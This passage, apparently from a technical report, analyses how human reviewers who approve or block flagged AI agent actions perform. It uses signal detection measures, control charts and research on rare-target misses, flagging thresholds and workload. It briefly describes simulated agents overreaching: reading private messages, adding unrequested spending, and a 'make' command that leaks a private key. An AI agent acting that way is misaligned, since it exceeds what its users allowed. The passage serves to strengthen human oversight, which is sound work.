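Where staffing allows, some reviewers should alternate between shifts. Suppose five people work only days, five work only nights, and true d' varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference between the shifts then has a standard error of at least 0.25, however many actions each person judges, because the night team may by chance have weaker reviewers. If all ten work both shifts, each person's day and night results can be compared directly, which removes most of this uncertainty.

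*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared results for 1,482 screeners who had each worked both at the checkpoint and in a quiet remote room. The odds of detecting a projected threat were about 11% higher in the remote room. The system did not record false alarms, so screeners there may have spotted more threats or just rejected more bags. Differences between screeners were larger than the effect of the room. In Buser and colleagues' trial, differences between screeners also explained 5.5 times as much variation in hits as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined.

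Comparisons based on audited real actions need to be adjusted for difficulty. Suppose reviewers on both shifts block 80% of obvious harms and 30% of subtle ones. If obvious harms make up 80% of the harmful actions by day and 40% by night, H will be 0.70 by day and 0.50 by night. Calculating H separately for each kind of harm, then weighting the results by the same mix for both shifts, removes the difference. With an even mix, H is 0.55 for both. F needs the same adjustment, because the shifts may also receive different kinds of harmless action.

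#### A control chart for each quantity

A control chart plots each month's estimate against a centre line set from a stable baseline period, with limits usually three standard errors either side. For a reviewer with a baseline d' of 1.81 and c of 0.65 who judges 20 harmful and 200 harmless test actions a month, the limits are about 0.86 and 2.76 for d', and 0.18 and 1.12 for c. A month with fewer test actions needs wider limits. The chart should show the reviewer's own estimates, because those from a multilevel model are pulled towards the group average and would make a real change look smaller.

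At these limits, the chart for c works quite well. If the criterion rises by 0.5, each month has a slightly better than even chance of producing a warning. The chart for d' is slow, because a fall of 0.5 has only about an 8% chance of crossing the limit in any month. A weighted running average does better:

new average = 0.2 × this month's d' + 0.8 × previous average

Its standard error settles at a third of the monthly one, so its limits lie about 0.32 from the centre line. A lasting fall of 0.5 would typically cross them after about five months instead of thirteen. It responds more slowly than the monthly points to a sudden, severe fall, so those points are worth keeping on the same chart.

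The chart detects only change, so a reviewer who already performed poorly during the baseline period will stay within its limits. Identifying such a reviewer requires comparing their results with colleagues' results on the same test actions.

#### Limiting false warnings

Tracking many reviewers produces false warnings even if none of them changes. With limits set at three standard errors, each point has about a 0.27% chance of giving a false warning when nothing has changed. Forty reviewers with two monthly charts each produce 960 points a year, so the organization would get two or three false warnings. If it used 95% intervals as limits, it would get about 48.

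Wider limits reduce the number of false warnings further. To keep the chance of any false warning in a month at 5% across the 80 charts, the limits must lie about 3.4 standard errors from the line. But the chance of detecting a 0.5 fall in d' in one month then drops from 8% to about 3%. It is usually better to keep the narrower limits and retest any reviewer who triggers a warning on a fresh set of test actions. The second result should be used alone, because the first was selected for being extreme and averaging the two would bias the estimate toward that extreme.

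## When harmful actions become rarer or more common in the queue

A warning on a reviewer's control chart may come from a change in the queue. Suppose a new version of an agent proposes fewer harmful actions, so the harmful share of flagged actions falls from 10% to 2%, and the reviewer starts missing a larger proportion of the harmful actions that remain. Fatigue could be the cause, but so could the rarity of harmful actions. In many experiments, people miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. Under some conditions, people instead respond to rarity by counting more things as targets.

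Whether reviewers should block less readily when harmful actions are rare depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful action compared with blocking a harmless one. The task here is to measure how far a reviewer's criterion shifts as the share of harmful actions changes, and whether sensitivity changes too.

### Rare targets in baggage and mammograms

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects in a simulated baggage screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that people in that study missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays contained one.

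Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, used a similar task and also reported d' and c. The analysis covered 97 students, who looked for a tool among everyday objects. They read beforehand how common tools would be and saw "Correct" or "Wrong" after every answer.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
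| 50% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 3.63 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.4% | 3.40 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.1% | 3.45 | 1.24 |

As tools became rarer, the miss rate rose fivefold while d' fell by only about 0.2. Most of the change was in the criterion, c, which fell fairly consistently by about 0.19 with each doubling of the odds that a display contained a tool. (That calculation isn't in the paper.) These figures come from a session without cameras. When the students knew they were being filmed, c was slightly lower and d' didn't change significantly, so reviewers who know they are being watched may be a little readier to block.

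Trained professionals show the effect too. WBUR (2011) reported on radiologists who missed 12% of cancers when they read 100 cases in one sitting, half of which showed cancer. They missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, including cancers they found in the single sitting. Jeremy Wolfe warned against treating 30% as the radiologists' normal miss rate, because the set contained many difficult cases. The comparison also lacks false-alarm rates, and people may try harder than usual when reading a special set of cases.

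One kind of target can be rare even when targets overall are common. In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues mixed targets of different frequencies, and people missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of a less common kind and 52% of the rarest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees dangerous deletions every day could still miss a leaked password, so the share of harmful actions should be recorded for each kind of harm as well as for the whole queue.

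### What 29 publications show together

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each comparison was between a low-prevalence condition, where 1% to 30% of displays contained a target, and a medium-prevalence condition, where 40% to 60% did. They measured differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

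For the criterion, c, g was −1.80 (95% interval −2.14 to −1.46). The minus sign means that c was lower at medium prevalence, so people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. The value of g is in standard deviations, not units of c. In Miyazaki's data, c changed by 1.05 between 50% and 2% prevalence, which is roughly four standard deviations because the students' criteria were so similar.

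The size of the shift varied a lot between studies. A new study's result should fall between −3.50 and −0.10, so an organization that repeated the experiment could find a very large shift or almost none. Shifts were larger in studies with larger gaps in prevalence, with each extra percentage point adding 0.054 to the size of g. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

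#### The part played by feedback

The shift in criterion was larger in studies that gave feedback after every decision than in studies that gave none, with g more negative by 0.97 (interval −1.86 to −0.08). Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that a "no" was correct, which strengthens the habit of saying "no". Feedback summarized at the end of a block had no detectable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

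The meta-analysis gives feedback more prominence than its evidence supports. The team ran 24 regressions and found two significant effects, for feedback and for the prevalence gap. At the 5% level, about one of the 24 would be significant by chance. The studies with and without feedback also differed in other ways. The experiments described below, which switch feedback on and off within one task, are better evidence that it matters.

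The average shift has two other problems. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, perhaps because journals were more likely to publish striking results, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between tasks are a more likely reason. They also had to leave out more than half of about 140 eligible comparisons because the necessary data were missing. These problems probably don't reverse the direction of the effect, but the typical shift could be smaller than 1.80.

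#### What a steady d' leaves open

For sensitivity, g was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which is compatible with no change or with slightly higher sensitivity at medium prevalence. A new study's result could fall anywhere from −0.66 to 0.92, so sensitivity may well change in some tasks.

Sensitivity can also fall while d' stays constant, because a stricter criterion raises d' when the slope is below 1. Miyazaki's average hit and false-alarm rates give a d' of about 3.45 at both 50% and 2% prevalence. With the slope of 0.6 from baggage screening, the same rates give a d_a of 3.25 at 50% and 2.71 at 2%, which would mean sensitivity fell. With a slope of 1, sensitivity is the same at both. Neither calculation is in the paper, and the published rates aren't enough to determine which slope is right. A test at an approval gate should collect confidence ratings in each condition to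 estimate the slope.

### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that the rarity of targets changes both people's decision criterion and how long they search before giving up. Other researchers have suggested that people who answer "no" hundreds of times start pressing the key before they have finished deciding. When reviewers approve or block agent actions, these causes would produce different patterns in the data.

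| Explanation | Errors | Time and files opened | Effect of an "undo" button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | H and F both fall, and subtle harm suffers most | Same files opened | Few misses reversed |
| Ending the search sooner | Misses concentrate on harm that only shows in unopened files | Faster approvals, fewer files opened | Few misses reversed |
| Habitual approval | Even blatant harm gets through | Very fast approvals | Many misses reversed within seconds |

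The evidence that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare comes mainly from how long they take to say "no". Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, analysed 380 people who searched for guns among everyday objects. Participants took 2.3 seconds to decide that a display had no gun when half the displays contained one, and 1.8 seconds when 4% did. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that people who search longer before saying "no" miss fewer rare targets.

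Time alone doesn't show whether a person looked at the target. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, review eye-tracking studies and distinguish targets people never looked at from targets they looked at but failed to recognize. A gate can make a similar distinction by logging whether the reviewer opened the folder before approving its deletion. A reviewer who opened the folder and still approved the deletion had the evidence but misjudged it.

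Fleck and Mitroff (2007) showed that habit can explain many misses. Their participants often knew that a target was there but had already answered, and they caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Miyazaki notes that allowing corrections had only a marginal effect on harder searches. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, describe an experiment in which people couldn't stop early and were very unlikely to press the wrong key. They still missed rare targets more often than common ones, so neither early stopping nor habit can be the whole explanation.

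Testers can check for habitual approvals by holding each planted action for ten seconds after the reviewer approves it and offering an "undo" button. They should record both the first and final answers. If the real gate has no undo button, they should calculate H from the first answer.

### When people widen the category instead

In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. The researchers named this effect prevalence-induced concept change. It lowers the criterion, whereas the low-prevalence effect raises it.

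Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback could determine whether people became less or more likely to report a target when it became rarer. People judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer and 600 without. After the first 200 dots in each condition, the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. People then became less likely to call a given dot blue if they were getting feedback, and more likely if they weren't. In both conditions, d' stayed about the same.

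Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to what people can observe about their own answers. People who get no feedback notice only that they're saying "blue" less often, may suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate by saying it more readily. People who get feedback see that most of their errors are now false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying "blue".

When blue dots were rare and people got feedback, some people failed to call even the bluest dots blue, not just the ambiguous ones. A stricter criterion alone wouldn't explain this. Reviewers who did the same with agent actions would let even blatantly harmful ones through, so they would seem to be approving actions without reading them.

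Concept change is less dependable than the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had people judge whether skin lesions were melanoma, with cancer in 20% or 50% of images. With feedback, people were clearly stricter at 20%. Without feedback, the criterion c was 0.31 at 20% and 0.34 at 50%, a difference that could be chance. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested novices and experts on spotting cancerous blood cells. Caruso and colleagues report that rarity made both groups stricter when they had feedback, and that neither group's criterion shifted significantly without it.

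Feedback isn't necessary for the low-prevalence effect if people know that targets are rare. The instructions in Goodhew and Edwards's gun search said that most displays would contain no gun, or that half would contain one, and the main task gave no feedback. The same 16 guns appeared in both conditions. People found 94.6% of them when guns were common and 86.1% when they were rare. Together with the false-alarm rates, these averages imply that c rose from about 0.31 to 0.78 while d' barely moved. (Goodhew and Edwards didn't calculate either, because many people made no false alarms.)

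| Task | Did people know the share? | Feedback after each answer? | When targets became rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools among objects (Miyazaki) | Yes | Yes | Much stricter |
| Guns among objects (Goodhew and Edwards) | Yes | No | Stricter |
| Blue dots (Lyu and colleagues) | No | Yes | Stricter |
| Blue dots (Lyu and colleagues) | No | No | Readier to say "blue" |
| Skin lesions (Wolfe) | No | Yes | Stricter |
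| Skin lesions (Wolfe) | No | No | No clear change |

People became stricter whenever they could learn that targets were rare. When they couldn't, they either widened the category or didn't change. The tasks also differ in that the first two involve searching a display and the rest involve classifying a single item.

### How quickly the criterion adapts

People can adjust to a gradual change in the share of targets. In one of Wolfe and Van Wert's experiments, prevalence rose and fell in a wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to say "no" changed with prevalence, but d' did not, according to the abstract that Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*.

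People can take longer to return to an earlier criterion. In Wolfe's study, after a block of 80 images with feedback, people were stricter in the next block if the first had few melanomas and readier to report cancer if it had many. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it didn't weaken significantly with the delay between blocks, which ranged from minutes to days. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. Lyu and colleagues found that people who had just finished a block with feedback and few targets stayed strict in the next block, which had no feedback, even though half of its early items were targets.

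Reviewers at a gate could adapt much more slowly than people did in these experiments, because the change in harmful share is likely to be smaller and harder to notice. After a drop from 50% to 10%, someone who learned whether each item was harmful would need about 8 items, on average, before the evidence favoured the new share by 20 to 1. After a rise from 1% to 3%, they would need about 230. A reviewer who handles 100 prompts a session and rarely learns which were harmful might take weeks to notice such a change, or never notice it.

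### Reading commands, emails and payments

Flagged agent actions differ from images of baggage in ways that could change the direction of the effect. A gun is a threat in any suitcase, but `rm -rf data/tmp` is harmful only if the folder holds something irreplaceable. An email that sends a customer list to an outside address may be a leak or part of a contract, and a payment to a new account may be fraud or a change of supplier. To judge these actions, reviewers have to find the relevant fact and decide whether it amounts to harm. Early stopping could affect the search, and concept change could affect the decision.

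Levari and colleagues provide the closest evidence on written material. They also asked people to judge proposals for scientific experiments, and Lyu and colleagues report that people judged more of the ambiguous proposals to be unethical as clearly unethical ones became rarer. A reviewer whose queue becomes safer might likewise start blocking actions that would have seemed acceptable before. But the participants weren't reviewing real work, and nobody was waiting for their approval.

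Reviewers get some feedback, but it is one-sided. A developer whose harmless command was blocked will probably complain within minutes, whereas a harmful approval may never come to light. Wolfe describes a similar imbalance at airports, where staff open a suspect bag on the spot but a missed weapon probably produces no feedback. Hearing mostly about false blocks could make reviewers less ready to block, even if they never learn what share of flagged actions is harmful. A report about one serious miss could have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues report that when Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's misses in the feedback after each block of trials in a mammography task, people became too ready to report cancer, even though it was rare.

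Checking IDs is somewhat closer to reviewing agent actions than screening baggage images is, because the examiner has to decide whether two pieces of evidence agree. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, found that people's criteria shifted with the share of fakes when they received explicit feedback. The paper also notes that complete feedback is impossible in real security work, since a system that could supply the right answer wouldn't need the examiner. In Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues' *You shall not pass* (2020), people made more errors on mismatched faces when mismatches were rare, and they were comparatively confident in those errors. If reviewers of agent actions do the same, their confidence ratings will be a poor guide to which approvals need a second look.

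The flagger also makes harm more common in the queue than in the agent's work as a whole. If 10% to 30% of flagged actions are harmful, that is a range researchers have studied relatively little. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, and few had them in more than 10%. Reviewers who know harm is rare will plausibly block less readily, but the size of the shift has to be measured at each gate.

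### A test with planned shares

The harmful share of a live queue rarely changes without something else changing too. A new agent or flagging rule also changes how hard the actions are to judge, so comparing results before and after can't isolate the effect of the share. Testers can isolate it by giving reviewers a separate queue of planted actions and copies of old prompts, none of which can run. They keep one set of test actions the same in every condition, as Goodhew and Edwards did with their 16 guns, and vary the rest to change the harmful share.

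| | 5% condition | 30% condition |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful test actions | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless test actions | 80 | 80 |
| Other harmful actions | 0 | 100 |
| Other harmless actions | 300 | 200 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |

H and F are calculated only from the 100 test actions, so neither difficulty nor the number of cases can differ between conditions. The number of cases matters because the correction for rates of zero depends on it. A reviewer who makes no false blocks gets a corrected F of about 0.01 with 50 harmless actions and 0.001 with 500. Going from 50 to 500 would raise c by 0.38 through this correction alone.

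No reviewer should judge the same action twice, so the testers need two matched sets of test actions. Half the reviewers see set A in the 5% condition and set B in the 30% condition, and the other half see the reverse. The harmful actions outside the test sets should include each kind of harm in the same proportions as the test sets.

In each condition, ten reviewers would make 200 decisions on harmful test actions and 800 on harmless ones. At the rates used in earlier examples (H = 0.60, F = 0.06), and treating decisions as independent, this gives 80% power to detect a change of about 0.45 in d' or 0.23 in c. If reviewers' criteria moved as much as those of Miyazaki's students, c would be about 0.57 higher when the share of harmful actions is 5% than when it is 30%. The criteria of reviewers who got no feedback and didn't know the share would probably move less, or in the other direction.

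#### Instructions and feedback

Reviewers in the test should have the same kind of information they have in their normal work. If the organization publishes monthly figures on harmful actions, they should see comparable figures, and if they normally learn only about false blocks, they should get only that feedback. Correcting every answer would probably exaggerate the shift. The report of the results should state what reviewers knew about the share of harmful actions, what feedback they got, and what they believed the share was. To measure that belief, testers can ask reviewers at the end of each condition to estimate how many actions in a hundred were harmful. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations people form from experience affect their searching differently from expectations based on instructions.

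If resources allow, a second group can take the same test but be told what share of the actions is harmful. If only that group's criterion shifts, the other reviewers hadn't noticed the change. In that case, any announcement about how safe the agents have become is likely to affect how reviewers judge their actions.

#### Time to adapt

Each condition needs a run-in period at the new share of harmful actions before the test period, which must have the same share. Harmful actions should be spread evenly through both periods. Four sessions of 100 prompts for the run-in and four for the test would be a reasonable first attempt. Plotting the criterion for each session shows whether it has settled. If it's still changing in the last two sessions, the result underestimates the full effect.

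Half the reviewers should start with the 5% condition and half with the 30% condition. Wolfe's results suggest that when reviewers have had feedback, a few days off won't remove the influence of the previous condition. Comparing the two groups on just their first condition avoids that influence, but the estimate is less precise because it compares different people. Returning some reviewers to their first condition at the end would show whether their criteria go back to where they started.

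#### How planted actions alter the share

The distortion from planting harmful actions in a live queue, described earlier, is greatest where real harm is rarest. If a queue has N real actions with a harmful share π, and testers add h harmful and b harmless plants, the new share is:

(πN + h) / (N + h + b)

| Real actions | Harmful among them | Harmful plants | Harmless plants | Share before | Share after |
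|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 10% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 1% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 1,980 | 1% | 1% |

The same 40 plants hardly change the share of harmful actions in a queue where it is 10%, but they nearly triple it where it is 1%. If c fell by 0.19 for each doubling of the odds, as it did for Miyazaki's students, it would fall by about 0.3 in the second queue. A reviewer who normally has an H of 0.60 and an F of 0.06 would then score about 0.71 and 0.10, so the test would overstate how many harmful actions the reviewer normally stops. A shift of 0.3 is probably near the upper limit, because the students knew the share and got feedback on every answer.

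Keeping harmful actions at 1% of the queue by adding planted harmless ones would triple the reviewer's work. Spreading the same plants over 10,000 real actions is more practical, although the result takes ten times as long. If that is too slow, testers can run the live test at two planting rates, such as 5 and 20 harmful plants per 1,000 actions. If c is clearly lower at the higher rate, the planting is affecting the reviewers, and the lower-rate result is closer to their ordinary behaviour.

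## When the flagging rule or the number of flags changes

The harmful share of a live queue often changes because someone adjusted the flagger. Many flaggers give each proposed action a risk score and hold actions that score above a threshold for review. If developers complain about too many prompts, the organization may raise the threshold. Reviewers then see fewer actions, and a larger share of them are harmful. The remaining harmless actions are also harder to recognize as harmless, because the higher threshold mostly removes actions that look safe.

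The table shows an invented example of one week's review queue at two flagging thresholds. A harmless action that is easy to judge might delete a folder called `cache`, and one that is hard to judge might delete `data/tmp` when its files happen to be replaceable.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 50 | 45 |
| Easy harmless actions | 900 | 42 |
| Hard harmless actions | 100 | 98 |
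| All flagged actions | 1,050 | 185 |
| Harmful share | 4.8% | 24% |
| Easy share of harmless actions | 90% | 30% |

At the higher threshold, five more harmful actions a week run without a prompt. The reviewer's hit rate, H, excludes them because it covers only flagged actions.

### An unchanged reviewer with a lower d'

Suppose the reviewer blocks 60% of harmful actions, 1% of easy harmless ones and 15% of hard harmless ones, whichever threshold is in use. The false-block rate, F, is then:

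Lower threshold: F = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.024

Higher threshold: F = 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.108

Raising the threshold lowers d' from 2.23 to 1.49 and c from 0.86 to 0.49, even though the reviewer treats each kind of action exactly as before. The lower values make the reviewer seem to have become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and readier to block. Developers would notice an improvement, because false blocks fall from 24 a week to 15.

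A real shift in criterion could happen at the same time, because the harmful share has risen fivefold and reviewers who notice may become readier to block. That would also lower c, and its effect can't be separated from that of the harder queue using the totals.

The flagger also affects which harmful actions reach the reviewer. At the block rates used earlier to compare shifts (80% for obvious harms and 30% for subtle ones), H is 0.60 when 60% of the flagged harms are obvious and 0.70 when 80% are. If a higher threshold caused this change by leaving more subtle harms unflagged, d' would be 1.76 instead of 1.49, and the reviewer would look better because fewer hard cases reached review.

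The more the flagger and the reviewer respond to the same features, the harder the queue becomes. Suppose the risk scores of harmful actions average two standard deviations above those of harmless ones, and the threshold flags 10% of harmless actions and 76% of harmful ones. If the scores correlate at 0.5 with how dangerous actions look to the reviewer, among harmless and harmful actions alike, the flagged harmless actions will look 0.88 standard deviations more dangerous than harmless actions in general. The flagged harmful actions will look only 0.20 standard deviations more dangerous than harmful actions in general, so the two averages end up 0.68 closer together. With a correlation of zero, neither average moves. A flagger that reacts to alarming folder names therefore leaves a harder queue than one that uses information the reviewer lacks, such as which folders have a backup.

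#### Comparing only the actions that both rules flag

If the system stores every risk score, the analyst can recalculate the earlier period's results using only the actions that would have passed the new threshold. In the example, this leaves 45 harmful and 140 harmless actions from the earlier week, and d' is 1.49 in both weeks. When an organization replaces its flagger, it can keep running the old one for a few weeks, without acting on its flags, to find out which actions both would have held. Limiting the comparison to actions that both rules would flag discards most of the harmless cases, but those cases made the comparison unfair.

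Another option is to grade harmless actions by difficulty and calculate F separately for each grade. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes software for experiments on security analysts, provides 73 alarms from an intrusion detection system (software that watches a network for signs of attack). The paper uses people's answers in an experiment to assess each alarm's difficulty and discrimination, meaning how well the alarm separates strong performers from weak ones. An organization could grade its test actions in the same way, using answers from reviewers who aren't part of the comparison.

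### When a model chooses what people see

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared people who reviewed all of an agent's actions with people who saw only the actions a model passed on to them. Participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond the tasks, and Yan calls these overreach. In the calculations below, overreach stands in for harmful actions, and denying a necessary action counts as a false block.

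One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For another group of 44, a model let eight required actions run and sent people only the other ten to review, which included all seven overreach actions.

| | All 18 actions shown | Ten actions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 142 of 238 (59.7%) | 166 of 308 (53.9%) |
| Required actions blocked, of those shown | 22 of 374 (5.9%) | 15 of 132 (11.4%) |
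| d' | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| c | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Yan doesn't calculate d' or c. The counts of blocked required actions are also inferred from completion rates of 94.1% and 96.9%. In the group that saw ten actions, people could block only the three required actions that the model showed them, so all 15 blocks must have been of those three.

F covers eleven required actions in the first group and only three in the second, so the fall of 0.5 in d' is not a fair measure of how the groups differ. The three were moving a promotional email to the trash, paying $35 for the ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The other eight, which the model let through, included searching the inbox and looking up the travel time, which people have little reason to block. A fair comparison needs the first group's block rate on the same three actions. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives this rate, but the study's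 participant records should contain it.

The first group's total of 22 blocks does set limits. Its d' on the ten shared actions depends on how many of those blocks fell on the three required ones:

| Blocks on the three shared required actions | F | d' |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 102 | 5.9% | 1.81 |
| 12 of 102 | 11.8% | 1.43 |
| 15 of 102 | 14.7% | 1.29 |
| 22 of 102 | 21.6% | 1.03 |

An even spread over the eleven required actions would give roughly six. The number is probably higher, because these three actions spend money or delete something. If it is 12, most of the apparent loss of sensitivity disappears, and if it is 15 or more, all of it does.

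The comparison of hit rates is fairer, since both groups judged the same seven overreach actions. The group that saw fewer prompts blocked them 5.8 percentage points less often. That difference is about 1.4 times the standard error, even if we treat every decision as independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

#### The call to the airport

One of the seven overreach actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. In the first group, 30 of 34 people approved it, as did 37 of 44 in the second. Most of them probably saw the call as helpful, in which case approving it wasn't a failure to recognize harm. Excluding the call raises the hit rates to 67.6% (138 of 204) and 60.2% (159 of 264), and d' to 2.02 and 1.47. The gap in d' between the groups stays at about half a unit. It would close only if about 16 of the first group's 22 blocks of harmless actions were on the three harmless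 actions that both groups saw.

The label therefore affects each group's measured sensitivity more than the comparison between groups. Some of the other overreach actions are also debatable, such as adding $12 of travel insurance. But people also approved actions they had earlier opposed. Participants in a third group said before the task whether the assistant should ever do certain things, and they later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions to which they had answered "never". They may have reconsidered or paid less attention.

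#### Rules that people wrote themselves

That third group of 35 people wrote their own flagging rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Their rules triggered prompts for 199 overreach actions, and they blocked only 66 of them (33%).

Part of the explanation could be that the rules changed who answered the prompts. Someone wary enough to choose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, which left less wary people to answer them. But this can't explain the whole difference. Participants' "never" rules blocked another 31 overreach actions, and their "allow" rules let 15 run. Even if those participants had been asked about all 46 and denied every one, the group would have blocked 112 of 245, or 46%, compared with 59.7% in the group that saw everything. Yan cautions that the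 study can't show why people approved more. Some of the 35 participants also joined after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

#### What limits the comparison

The groups contained different people and differed in more than what the model passed. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts in the first group and 70% in the second. The second group also knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so a prompt was itself a warning. Participants spent about 11 minutes on an invented day, with none of their own money or data at stake.

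Dividing total intervention time by the number of prompts gives an average of 7.9 seconds per prompt in the first group and 12 seconds in the second. People may have taken more care when they had fewer prompts, or the ten remaining actions may have needed more thought. Because 18 prompts is a light load, the study is better evidence about selection by a flagger than about fatigue.

### What a heavier workload could change

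A reviewer with more flagged actions has less time for each. Suppose reading a prompt takes 15 seconds and inspecting the folder it affects takes another minute. In two hours, a reviewer can inspect the folder for each of 60 flagged actions. With 160, the reviewer has time to inspect only half the folders. If the reviewer's H and F are 0.80 and 0.05 after inspecting a folder, but 0.50 and 0.20 after only reading the prompt, the overall rates at 160 actions are 0.65 and 0.125, and d' falls from 2.49 to 1.54. The loss will be smaller if the reviewer chooses well which folders to open.

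More time per flag helps reviewers only if they have useful information to look at. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs `make`, a standard command for building software, which sets off a chain of scripts, one of which leaks the user's private key and corrupts it. A reviewer who sees only the word `make` can't tell that this will happen, so sensitivity may be poor for such actions no matter how many prompts the reviewer has to answer.

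Workload can also move the criterion, c. Blocking an action often means writing a reason and then reviewing whatever the agent tries next, so a hurried reviewer may approve doubtful actions to save time. A reviewer who fears being blamed for a disaster may instead block any action they don't have time to check. Approving doubtful actions raises c and blocking unchecked ones lowers it, and either can happen without a change in sensitivity.

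Finally, a reviewer may stop reading some prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The survey doesn't show how many harmful actions got through, or whether the number of prompts caused these lapses.

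#### Evidence from email and medical slides

Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, had people classify emails as legitimate or as phishing, which tries to trick people into revealing information or downloading harmful software. They varied the number of emails in one experiment, the share of phishing in another, and both in a third. A heavy load made the task seem harder in the first experiment and reduced accuracy in the third when half the emails were phishing. Sensitivity could fall when phishing was rare. Detection was near chance throughout, which left little room for a heavy load to make it worse. A heavy load could reduce accuracy more among reviewers who start out more capable.

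In *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) used a design better suited to comparing volumes. Each of 26 people handled 15 emails in one 15-minute period and 30 in another, with the order varied between people. When they had 30 emails, they spent half as much time reading each one but didn't click on significantly more phishing links or attachments.

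That result is weak evidence that volume is harmless. Each period contained two phishing emails, so there were only 52 encounters at each volume. If people clicked on about 30% of them, the click rates at the two volumes would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points for the difference to be significant, treating the encounters as independent. The phishing share also halved, from 13% to 7%, when the number of emails doubled, so an increase in clicks could have come from rarity rather than workload. Clicks also measure only misses. An unplanned analysis found that people under the heavier load clicked more on phishing related to their task than on unrelated phishing. A hurried reviewer might likewise be more likely to miss a harmful deletion during a cleanup job, where deletions are expected.

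Medical laboratories have faced a new flagger and a larger workload at the same time. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, a study of decisions about medical images, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration raised the daily workload for people who screen cell samples from 100 slides to 200 if they use an automated imaging system. It also cites research in which screening time fell from 5 minutes a slide to 3.7, the share of slides reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

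Those figures don't include a false-positive rate, but they hint at a stricter criterion. If the false-negative figures are shares of the abnormal slides, the extra misses explain less than 0.4 points of the 2.1-point fall in abnormal reports. The rest must come from fewer false positives or from healthier patients. (This calculation isn't in the paper.)

#### Evidence from security alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) provides enough data to estimate both types of error. Participants recruited at a university decided whether to dismiss alarms or escalate them to a senior analyst. Each alarm was about a user who had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. Everyone judged 50 alarms, so the volume didn't vary. Half the alarms were false for 25 participants, and 86% were false for another 26. The false alarms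 in both groups came from the same pool, which should have kept their difficulty similar.

| | Half the alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (H) | 78% | 69% |
| False alarms escalated (F), calculated | 28% | 23% |
| Escalated alarms that were real, average per person | 80% | 42% |
| Time per alarm | 15.6 s | 21.4 s |
| d', calculated | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| c, calculated | −0.09 | 0.12 |

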